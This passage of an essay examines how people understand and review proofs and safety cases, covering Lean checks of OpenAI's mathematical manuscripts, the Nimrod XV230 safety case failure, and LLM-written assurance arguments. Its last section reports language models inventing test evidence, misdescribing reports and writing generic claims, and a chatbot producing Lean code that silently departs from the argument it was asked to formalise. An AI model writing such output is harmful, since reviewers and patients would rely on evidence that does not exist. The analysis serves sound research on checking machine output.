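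Two replies appeared the following year. In *Computer Proof*, Teller (1980) argued that surveyability concerns how people find out that something is a proof and has no bearing on whether it is one. On this view, a computer is a new tool for checking proofs. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, Detlefsen and Luker (1980) pointed out that people doing long calculations on paper also rely on experience, since they trust their own memory and attention.

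The replies are persuasive about verification. People can also fail to verify a long proof by reading it. The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recounts how referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify it as a whole. Hales then looked for a way to have a computer check it.

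But surveyability is also a poor measure of understanding. Someone could check every line of a long calculation without seeing its purpose. And a student can learn Appel and Haken's strategy in ten minutes and correctly say what would overturn the proof (a missing fragment, or one that the computer wrongly ruled out) without ever looking at the computer's output. Assurance cases rely on this kind of understanding when they cite a mathematical proof as evidence and leave its details outside the argument.

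### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, putting it in their own terms and using the theorem in other work, rather than by checking a long formal derivation. A theorem that is used in many places has many chances to produce an absurd result, so errors tend to be found. They argued that proofs about programs would never earn trust in this way, because such proofs are long and dull and nobody would want to discuss them with a colleague.

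The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected in a letter that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and mathematicians cannot settle the matter by election. Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, also denied that social acceptance makes a proof valid. He shared the doubts about verifying programs, but his reason was that a program runs on a physical machine, and no proof can guarantee how a machine will behave.

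Kempe's proof partly supports both sides. His colleagues accepted the false proof for eleven years, which shows that acceptance does not guarantee correctness, but the person who found the error was also a colleague.

The Riemann proof shows that a social process can continue even when nobody reads the proof, because people check other things instead. Experts vetted the statement, strangers repeated the compilation, and outsiders contributed checkers. The same process can also produce some understanding. Peter Scholze, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, still had small doubts about a difficult theorem of his. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), a team under Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it.

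Most assurance cases get little of this, because few outsiders read them and nobody builds on them as mathematicians build on a theorem.

### What does it take to understand?

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is a kind of knowledge. *Knowing the Answer, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (Pritchard, 2008) gives the example of a father who tells his young son that a house burned down because of faulty wiring. The son now knows why the house burned down, but he doesn't seem to understand why, because he has no idea how faulty wiring can start a fire.

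On one view, he lacks an ability. Woodward (2003), in *Making Things Happen*, holds that a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether the house would have burned if someone had switched off the power. Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, applies a similar idea to understanding. On her account, someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation, give it in their own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar but not identical case. She argues that a person can know why something is so without having these abilities.

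On the other view, understanding is knowledge, and the son just needs to know more. *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) and *Understanding and Knowing* (Sliwa, 2015) both defend this view. If the son also knew how current heats a damaged wire, he could answer the question about the power supply.

Whether understanding is knowledge or an ability matters when someone briefs a manager on a safety case. A sufficiently thorough briefing might supply knowledge, but if understanding is an ability, the manager may also need practice, because someone can memorise twenty correct answers and still be unable to answer a new question. On either view, an examiner should test the manager with questions that the text doesn't answer.

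### Four tests for a reviewer

The table lists four tests, based on this, of whether a reader understands the original infusion-pump argument. For the third, an examiner secretly changes one detail in a copy of the argument. In the changed copy, the engineers ran the bench test of uncontrolled flow with the pump at the same height as the patient.

| Test | Question | An answer that passes | An answer that fails |
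|---|---|---|---|
| Name the evidence that carries most weight | Which of the three reports matters most, and why? | The fault-injection report. G4 covers every possible software fault, and if software also performs the rate check, G2 depends on it too. | The fault-injection report, because 500 is the largest number of trials. |
| Say which claims fall if an assumption fails | What if a bag holds the drug at twice the concentration on its label? | It depends on whether "rate" means the volume of fluid or the amount of drug. | All of them, because assumption A1 applies to everything beneath G1. |
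| Find a planted flaw | What is wrong with this copy? | Gravity drives uncontrolled flow, so a test with a level pump hardly tests it. | Nothing. G3 has a report, and the flow stayed below the maximum. |
| Restate the argument without its wording | How would you explain this to a ward manager? | We know three ways this pump could run too fast. Each has a safeguard that worked in tests, but one test used older software. | The pump does not deliver too much drug, because the manufacturer has dealt with each hazard. |

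The second test shows that understanding an argument takes more than following its arrows. Software could find every claim that A1 applies to and report that all four are at risk. But if the hospital sets its maximum in millilitres per hour, a double-strength bag doesn't change whether G1 to G4 are true, because the fluid flows no faster, yet the patient still gets twice the intended dose. If the maximum is in milligrams per hour, all four claims lose their support. A reader who tries to answer will notice that the argument omits the unit, which is another flaw.

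The examiner has to ask for reasons because, as in the first test, a reader can name the right report based only on its biggest number. In the fourth test, the failing answer would sound competent in a meeting because it repeats the diagram's wording, but it omits the outdated test.

A pass on a comprehension test applies only to the reader who took it and the time they were allowed, and the examiner should record both. Someone has to understand the argument before anyone can write the questions, and for the Riemann proof there may not yet be anyone qualified to do that.

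### Reading OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of computing. A human editor made one write-up, on the Riemann zeta function, more readable.

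Mathematicians had trouble with the rest. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Lee concludes that even experts cannot understand at least some of the papers, and asks who should make sense of them.

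Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that one of OpenAI's proofs simplified his research. He was glad to have the problem solved, but doubted whether anyone understood the proof even weeks later, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. Kim could use the theorem without knowing why it holds. His mentor Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, thinks it is important to know both what the answer is and why it is right.

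These are reactions to particular papers. They don't reveal what proportion of the 722 an expert could read, given enough time.

The verification is also less complete than "many with Lean proofs" suggests. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, says about 45% of the papers have some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. It also revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*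 (2026).

For its proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, OpenAI published a paper for people to read and Lean code for computers to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two do not match. In one lemma, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers conclude that the Lean code does not guarantee that the paper is right, but they do not claim that it is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

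Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it produced a correct proof with the correct factors. The theorem was now verified, but the argument that a person would read still contained the wrong factorisation.

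The same can happen with a safety case and its summary. If engineers verify a 500-page case and a manager reads a ten-page report on it, the manager may understand an argument that nobody has verified.

### Does the person who decides need to understand?

For many mathematicians, understanding is the purpose of the work. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. A hospital manager who has to approve the pump, by contrast, wants patients to come to no harm, and a reliable verdict from someone else might be enough.

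Verification alone is not enough, partly because a verifier can be used to prove the wrong claim. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it would compile, so the mistake would come to light. A wrong claim that happens to be true is more dangerous because it can be proved. G1 would be such a claim if a patient were harmed by being left too long on a permitted rate.

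Strictly, this is a reason to understand the claim and its definitions, which a manager could do without following the argument. Even that can be a lot of work. Buzzard describes a machine-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups in which the definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines of code. He has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. Following the argument also helps a reader question the claim. Someone who notices that no branch of the argument mentions the length of an infusion has a reason to re-examine what "too much" means in the claim.

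Understanding also helps when circumstances change. Suppose an ambulance crew wants to use the pump but has to hang it higher above the patient. Someone who knows that height drives uncontrolled flow will ask how high the pump stood in the bench test. A manager who has only the verdict can order a new verification, but first has to realise that the old one no longer applies. Similarly, in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's results could do all sorts of new things with them. He allows that people could leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models, if they are happy to.

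The need for someone to take responsibility is a weaker reason to require understanding than it first appears, because an organisation can accept blame and promise corrections without anyone there understanding what went wrong. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026), OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of proofs whose arguments its model had generated. But an injured patient's family will want to know why the manager thought the pump was safe. "The reviewers approved it" is an honest answer, and may be sufficient if the manager had good grounds for trusting the reviewers.

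People rely on such grounds all the time. Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that deferring to experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself. He cited a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. A manager with no software training will probably judge the fault-injection report better by asking an engineer than by forming a private opinion. A little understanding can even do harm, because a clear but mistaken argument like Kempe's may persuade someone who would otherwise have asked for help.

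This objection refutes the idea that whoever decides must understand everything. Understanding is still necessary, though, because trust in experts must ultimately rest on something trustworthy. For a proof in Lean, that can be a small checking program, which other people have independently rewritten and compared with the original. No such program exists for the step from G2, G3 and G4 to G1 as the manufacturer wrote it, so at least one of the people who approve that step has to check it themselves rather than rely on someone else's approval.

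So the work of understanding can be divided, within limits. Specialists can vouch for the test reports. At least one reviewer needs to understand enough of the whole argument to notice connections between branches, such as a shared part. The manager needs to understand the top claim, the conditions under which it holds and the doubts that remain. If the argument is as short as the pump's, the manager could pass the four tests on it in an hour or so. For a 500-page case, the manager will depend on a summary, and someone who has read both the summary and the full case has to confirm that the summary gives the argument the reviewers checked.

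## Does review find real flaws, and what helps readers understand?

Researchers know little about whether safety cases make systems safer or how often reviewers find the flaws in them. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the empirical evidence weak, although all three work at the University of York, where GSN began. Because researchers have rarely measured the effects of other safety activities either, the three don't conclude that safety cases are useless. They ask whether the money spent on a safety case would improve safety more if it were spent on something else, such as following a detailed standard.

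### What the existing studies can show

NASA commissioned two of the broadest studies. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of industries and reviewed the methods for evaluating them. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, then turned to effectiveness. According to Habli and colleagues, they extracted seven claims about assurance cases:

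- They succeed where they are suitable.
- They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
- They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
- They organise information more effectively.
- They meet the challenges of certifying modern systems.
- They offer an efficient route to certification.
- They give a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

The first claim can hardly be disproved, because after any failure someone can say that the assurance case was unsuitable. None of the seven is a direct claim that accidents become rarer or that reviewers catch more mistakes. Their support comes from published literature, little of it systematic, and from interviews in which people assess their own methods. The interviews by Diemert and colleagues have the same limit, as does *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*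 (2018), which is based on interviews with nine practitioners and experts. Engineers can describe what they do and what they find useful, but not the flaws that everybody missed. Habli and colleagues regard reports on large projects with safety cases, such as one on the Channel Tunnel, as little more than detailed anecdotes.

Better studies are hard to run because accidents are rare, most safety cases are confidential, and nobody will pay to assure the same aircraft twice for comparison. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to begin with a step-by-step theory of how a safety case changes what people do. Researchers could then test the early steps without waiting for accidents.

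In one proposed study, developers of aircraft software would use one of three approaches: a safety case in GSN, a detailed log showing that every hazard is tolerable, or the documents that the DO-178C guidelines require. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out how well engineers understand the ways software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation.

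Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous and clearer argument would make very little difference for the wheel brakes of a piloted airliner, but would reduce safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. Engineers understand brakes well, but the taxiing software solves an unfamiliar problem in an unfamiliar way, so it needs more explaining. A study might also find that safety cases help only under certain conditions, such as when developers expect a regulator to review them rigorously.

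Even this study might be inconclusive, because five years could bring too few events to compare. Habli and colleagues prefer experiments but think observing real projects one at a time is more practical. An observer can see whether an argument changed an engineer's mind, but not what would have happened without it.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, RAF Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. According to Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the crew received a fire warning and a smoke warning within 90 seconds of the end of mid-air refuelling. The aircraft exploded six minutes after the first warning, at about 3,000 feet. The crew could not reach the burning part of the fuselage, which had no automatic fire suppression.

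The Nimrod had a duct that carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. JPT's *Risk management* explains that the duct passed close to fuel pipes, along the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool. The duct could reach about 400 degrees. The manufacturer fitted it in about 1969 and extended the hot-air system ten years later. The most likely source of the fuel was the refuelling equipment, which dated from about 1989 in its permanent form.

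Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led a two-year inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He found that a safety case had been the best opportunity to find these design flaws before anyone died. The safety case was prepared between April 2001 and March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the extract in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

The people who prepared the safety case listed the duct's fire risk as Hazard H73, but nobody had assessed it properly. They also failed to address the missing fire suppression. The executive summary of the review, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames three organisations.

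| Organisation | Its part in the safety case | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Carried out the first two phases | It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Managed the work, accepted it and carried out the third phase | It put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully and signed the work off. It later classed H73 as "Tolerable". |
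| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Independent adviser | It sent a badly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions and signed the work off without reading any of the reports. |

A reviewer could have found the problem with H73 at the handover by opening the reports and asking why so many entries were unfinished. A hazard that is still open resembles a claim with no support, which reviewers using Kelly's method look for in the second step, before any expert criticism. The project team relied on the manufacturer's assurances, and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, also approved the work. But QinetiQ's staff had not read the reports, so they would probably have approved a bad safety case as readily as a good one.

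The second failure was a misjudgement in the third phase, when the project team did consider H73 but decided that the risk was tolerable. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and so treated the safety case as paperwork. They had evidence against that assumption, because a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, while the work was still under way. The air and ground crews at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, might have challenged the assumption, but nobody involved them and few of them knew that the safety case existed. The ministry was also reorganising its support for aircraft at the time, under a target of cutting costs by 20% in five years.

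Haddon-Cave concludes that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. He knew where the fire had started, whereas a reviewer in 2004 would have faced a long list of open hazards without knowing which one would prove fatal. Hindsight may therefore make H73 look more obvious than it was. Even so, the reviewers should not have accepted any of the unfinished work as complete, and they did not need to know which hazard mattered most to reject it.

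Nimrod is strong evidence that a signature on a safety case doesn't prove anyone has read it. Someone who relies on an approval therefore needs to know what the reviewers opened, what they asked and which answers they rejected. Nobody reviewed the Nimrod safety case carefully, so it is poor evidence about how well careful review works.

### Were Nimrod's problems typical?

*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Several make a reviewer's work harder. The safety cases were very long, sometimes to justify an invoice, and were written in obscure language. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to examine the process of producing the safety case rather than its substance.

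Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told him that auditors checked paperwork instead of what happened in practice, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Similar findings from inquiries in two different industries suggest that the problem is not confined to one aircraft. But both inquiries followed disasters, and safety cases that work don't get public inquiries, so these two can't show how common the problem is.

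Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. He recommended that the armed forces write their own instead of outsourcing them, give front-line crews a major role, keep the documents short and rename them "Risk Cases". In a public statement, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The new name doesn't seem to have lasted. The Military Aviation Authority's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the mistakes made with Nimrod but still uses the term "safety case".

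### How many flaws do careful readers find?

Greenwell and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in real safety cases before they compiled their list of 33 fallacies. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked every passage they thought was badly reasoned, and then agreed on a final list.

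| Safety case | Part they read | Reader A | Reader B | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical distance between aircraft over Europe | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Underground store for radioactive waste in Switzerland | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| European airspace as a whole | 2 pages, mainly GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

One flaw in the first safety case concerned flight crew training. The authors claimed to have sufficient direct evidence that the training design was valid, and gave four premises. Three of them stated only that somebody had specified various parts of the training programme, which does not support the claim because a bad programme can also be fully specified. In the waste case, reader A objected that the authors claimed to have treated uncertainties cautiously but gave no evidence of it.

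The final lists contain 45 fallacies, and the tallies imply that at most eight of them had been marked by both readers. Part of the gap is because the first safety case repeated one weak inference 15 times, and reader B marked every instance while reader A stopped after the first few. If that inference counts as a single flaw, the lists contain 31 distinct flaws, of which only five were found by both readers. Each reader also marked two passages in the first safety case as ambiguous or misleading, but not the same two.

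The small overlap suggests that both readers missed many flaws. Working independently, reader A found 24 of the 31 distinct flaws and reader B found 12, including five that reader A also found. If reader A found the same share of all the flaws in the three documents as of reader B's 12, the total would be 24 × 12/5, or about 58, and the two readers together would have missed about 27. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. With an overlap of only five, the estimate is very rough, and it would be too high if the readers tended to notice different kinds of flaw. Even so, a developer should not assume that a second reader will find whatever the first one missed.

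These figures do not show that the airspace or the waste store was unsafe. Greenwell and colleagues assessed only the form of the arguments, and both airspace cases were preliminary. The two readers also decided between themselves what counted as a fallacy and had no outside standard to check their judgments against. They agreed to withdraw one objection to the waste case, so careful readers can also report flaws that aren't there.

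An experiment with planted flaws avoids this problem because the experimenter knows where the flaws are. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials in which students and professional engineers would mark the fallacious arguments in a set, some using the list of fallacies and some without it. Comparing the groups' scores would show whether the list makes reviewers more accurate. A high score would still not show that reviewers could find a missing hazard, which requires knowledge of the system as well as logic.

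### Diagrams, tables and prose

Greenwell and colleagues found far more fallacies per page in the two airspace cases, where they read mainly GSN, than in the waste case, which was written as text. Authors may reason worse when they draw diagrams, or flaws may be easier to see in a diagram. The difference could also be unrelated to notation, since the documents had different authors and subjects. A fair comparison of the formats would need the same argument in each.

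Experienced people disagree about which format helps readers most. SCSC expects readers to find the argument in a GSN diagram easily. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams several yards long, and warns that people find false comfort in complexity. Tim Kelly, who helped develop GSN, similarly warns that coloured, hyperlinked diagrams can dazzle both their makers and their readers.

Heavner and Holloway (2017) point out that diagrams can be difficult for people who are not graphically inclined. They offer two alternatives, a monograph-style layout and a table, which also give authors more freedom to add detail. If they are right, the best format depends on the reader, and a regulator might reasonably ask for the same argument in more than one format, though someone would then have to check that the versions match.

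An experiment comparing formats should measure comprehension, speed and error detection separately, because a format may improve one and worsen another. In a diagram of the pump argument, for example, a reader might quickly notice that a hazard has no evidence beneath it. But the boxes leave little room to explain why three hazard claims are enough for G1, so the same reader might accept that step without thinking. A reader of a prose version might take longer but question the step.

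The experimenter could plant several kinds of flaws, such as a missing report, a test of the wrong software release and an incomplete list of hazards. Readers would answer questions like those in the four tests of understanding, then mark whatever they thought was wrong. The experimenter would record how long they took, how many planted flaws they found and how many sound steps they wrongly rejected.

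Such an experiment would need a fairly large number of readers. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, one reader found twice as many distinct flaws as the other in the same documents. If three people read diagrams and three read prose, a difference between the groups might only reflect who was in them. One remedy is to give each person two different arguments, one as a diagram and one as prose, and to swap the formats for half of the readers. Researchers can then compare each reader's results in the two formats.

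Habli and colleagues propose testing a related hypothesis about formal logic. More rigour might help engineers up to a point, but beyond that, mathematical notation and automation might make it harder for people to talk to one another and hide doubts that are difficult to express in symbols.

### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

A more basic criticism is that writing a safety case may itself do harm. Habli and colleagues attribute this view to a 2011 paper by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents. She worries about confirmation bias, because an engineer whose task is to argue that the pump is safe may give little thought to how it could hurt someone. Haddon-Cave similarly criticized military safety cases, calling them "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers set out to show that a platform was safe instead of asking why it might not be.

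Habli and colleagues take the risk of bias seriously, but they say some other criticisms rest on false premises, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only when a system is finished. Researchers at York and Adelard have long advised developers to build the safety case along with the system, while its findings can still change the design. But the premise can be true of old equipment. XV230 entered service in 1969, and work on its safety case began in 2001. By then a redesign would have been expensive, and the people involved had 30 years of flights to reassure them.

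The main reply to Leveson is that a safety case exposes reasoning that would otherwise stay hidden. Rushby also treats confirmation bias as the main human weakness in judging assurance cases, but his attempt to reconstruct the unstated argument behind one section of DO-178C supports this reply. The section covers the review of high-level requirements for aircraft software, and he suggests its purpose is to show that these requirements match those of the whole system. This means showing that they correctly include everything the system needs and that they include nothing else.

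Rushby found objectives in DO-178C that correspond to both claims, but also five more whose purpose he had to work out. One is that the requirements must be verifiable, which he suggests makes the comparison between the two sets of requirements more trustworthy but does not directly support either claim. An engineer can meet all the objectives without learning what they are for, and would then find it hard to tell whether a new kind of software makes one objective pointless or calls for another.

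Standards, however, have a good record. In 2015, Rushby knew of no serious airliner incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. Habli and colleagues found no comparable record for safety cases. But the standards' record comes from fairly familiar aircraft, and Rushby doubts how far it applies to new kinds of system.

Leveson's criticism and the reply to it can both be true. Writing a safety case could make its author more biased and still improve the final decision, because the visible reasoning helps a later reader correct the author's mistakes. This requires an independent reader who is willing to object, which the Nimrod safety case did not have.

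Researchers could test the effect on authors directly. They could give two groups of engineers the same documents about a pump with several hidden dangers, then ask one group to argue that the pump is safe and the other to list the ways it could cause harm. If the second group found many more of the dangers, Leveson's worry would be justified, and developers would have good reason to start with defeaters.

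Rewording the top claim may not be enough to prevent confirmation bias. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, recommended arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than "the system is safe". This is more honest, since no system is absolutely safe, and it directs attention to the hazards. But people can be just as eager to confirm that a risk is under control. The Nimrod project team was already judging risks one at a time when it classed hazard H73 as "Tolerable".

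## What goes wrong in machine-written assurance arguments, and how are they checked?

An assurance case for a complex system can take several months to write, according to Yu and colleagues. Researchers have therefore tried using large language models (LLMs) to write them. These programs learn from large amounts of text to produce plausible new text, and they can write a fluent safety case for a pump even if nobody has tested it.

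### Three ways to generate a case

The simplest way to generate a safety case with a language model is to describe the system in a prompt and ask for the case in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The model then has to supply the structure, the hazards and the evidence from the prompt and its training.

An assurance case pattern gives the model less freedom. A pattern is a reusable template with placeholders, such as "{hazard} does not cause {harm}", and a slot beneath for a test report. *SmartGSN* (Odu, Méndez Beltrán and colleagues, 2024) presents an online tool that works this way. The user supplies facts about the system and a pattern in a formal syntax, and the tool sends both to one of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo. It then draws the result as a GSN diagram, which the user corrects by hand. The tool is meant to speed up first drafts. A pattern keeps the structure orderly, but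 a model may fill the slot for a test report when no report exists.

LLMs can also work from design documents or regulations. Some researchers have generated arguments about data protection from the text of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Older programs, like the one Ul Muram and colleagues used for a spacecraft control system, build arguments from a structured model of the development process, so each statement can be traced to an entry in that model. An LLM paraphrases prose, and a reader can't tell from the resulting argument which document a claim came from, or whether it came from any.

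### Why similarity to a human-written case proves little

Sivakumar and others had GPT-4 generate safety cases in GSN. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, call the results a moderate success, limited by the model's incomplete knowledge of the field. They also report that Odu and others compared generated cases with existing ones in 2025 and found the output "relatively good" but not good enough to certify a mission-critical system without human intervention.

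The SmartGSN paper instead tests whether the tool can recognise the pattern behind a finished case. Its five cases cover collision avoidance for drones, an underwater vehicle, an infusion pump, messaging software and an AI system that predicts eye disease from scans. Odu and colleagues report that the tool did this well. But each case has fewer than 30 elements, compared with around 500 in an industrial one, and all five were public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

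SmartGSN accepts a match when every similarity score reaches a threshold. One of the scores is BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much wording two texts share. Shared wording is a poor guide to whether a claim is true. For example, G4 in the pump argument is "A software fault does not drive the pump above the maximum." If a model drops the word "not", the ten remaining words all match the original, but the claim means the opposite. "No program error can make the motor exceed the hospital's limit" means nearly the same as G4 but shares only two of its eleven words. Scores that compare meanings handle the paraphrase better, but they can also be high for two sentences on the same subject that contradict each other.

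The human-written case may also be wrong. Greenwell and colleagues listed 45 fallacies in parts of three published safety arguments, and a model that reproduced those arguments word for word would get a perfect score when graded against them.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, and models have improved a great deal since, so these results don't show how often the models of late 2026 fail. But newer models still make mistakes in careful-looking work, such as the sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts.

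### Typical failures

Suppose the pump's manufacturer asks a model to write a new branch about wrongly stored drug limits, the hazard missing from the original argument. This invented example shows five ways the branch could go wrong.

| Failure | What the model writes | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented evidence | "A test of 250 limit entries on release 3.2 found no errors." | Nobody ran this test. |
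| Misdescribed evidence | "The user test with 30 nurses shows that staff enter limits correctly." | The nurses entered rates. Pharmacists enter the limits, and none took part. |
| Generic claim | "A robust process, in line with best practice, protects the limits." | The sentence would fit any pump, and most banks. |
| Missing hazard | Nothing about units | A pharmacist may enter the right number in the wrong unit. |
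| Step that does not follow | "The software rejects limits outside the permitted range, so every stored limit is correct." | A limit of 100 may be within the range even though the hospital chose 10. |

Generic claims may be the hardest of these to deal with. A reviewer can show that a test never happened, but terms like "robust" and "best practice" are so vague that no fact clearly contradicts them.

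Researchers have seen some of these failures in related tasks. Yu and colleagues had LLMs review assurance cases and found that the models sometimes made things up and often wrote comments too generic to help a developer. In data that Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed, two experts scored 75 machine-written doubts about a car's cruise control. One expert rated the stated reason generic in 19 doubts, and the other expert did so in 24. These studies concern reviews and doubts, so they don't show how often complete machine-written cases have the same faults.

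People make all of these mistakes too, but a human author who doesn't know something often leaves a gap or writes awkwardly, which warns the reader. A model can fill that gap in the same confident prose as the rest of the argument.

### Checks, from weakest to strongest

Software can quickly check whether a generated case follows the notation and the pattern. It would catch a claim with nothing beneath it or an unfilled placeholder. But it would also pass the entire branch in the table, because each sentence can be in the right kind of box with a reference attached. A model can easily follow a pattern that is already in its prompt, so a tidy diagram is weaker evidence of care in a machine-written case than in one an engineer drew.

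Tracing every piece of evidence to a real and current document catches more. A reviewer who asks for the report on 250 limit entries will find that none exists, and one who opens the user test will see that the nurses entered rates and can confirm which software release they used. Doing this by hand is slow. According to *OntoGSN* (2025), engineers usually keep an assurance argument as a graph separate from the evidence, and most tools concentrate on displaying the links. *OntoGSN* offers a formal vocabulary for GSN, so that a database can hold the argument and programs can query it. A program could then flag a missing file or an outdated release, but somebody still has to read the evidence to judge whether it supports the claim.

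Tracing references cannot reveal a missing hazard, because there is no reference to follow. It also cannot reveal a bad inference from good reports or establish that a report is true. Whether the report is true matters more if a model wrote it as well as the argument.

A developer can find some missing hazards by generating the case again and comparing the versions, which can differ because LLMs choose their words partly at random. Odu and colleagues left this randomness at its default setting. If only one version mentions units, an engineer has a hazard to investigate. If the 250 entries become 400 in the next version, the number probably has no source. Such differences are only hints, whereas tracing settles whether a report exists. Agreement between versions is weak evidence that the case is right, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things, and a hazard that the design documents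 omit may be missing every time. A model from a different AI company might include the hazard, unless it was trained on much the same text.

Independent human criticism is the first check that could find all five failures. A pharmacist who read the branch might think of units immediately, and would know that a permitted limit isn't always the right one. The trouble is that human judgement varies. Rohlinger and colleagues measured how far the two experts agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

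κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The experts gave the same score to the reasons in 42 of the 75 doubts about cruise control, or 56%. Chance alone would give about 57%, so kappa was −0.02. On other parts of the doubts, and on a second system at the CERN particle physics laboratory, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.44. Kappa for the reasons was low partly because both experts gave most of them the top score, which made agreement by chance likely. Still, a developer who consults one expert can't assume that another would agree. Human critics also can't find hazards that nobody has thought of, and they may not have time to check everything, since a model can write pages faster than anyone can read them.

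Formal proof is the strongest check where engineers can put the claims into symbols. A proof checker accepts or rejects each line by fixed rules, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. For example, engineers might prove that the pump's software rejects every limit outside the permitted range. To prove that every stored limit is correct, they would also need the premise that the range contains only correct limits, and any pharmacist could tell them that this premise is false.

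Proof is the strongest check on an argument's reasoning, but a proof checker can't detect a false premise, a mistranslated sentence or a missing hazard. If a manufacturer relies on a proof without tracing its premises to the evidence, the reasoning may be valid but depend on a test that never happened.

### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

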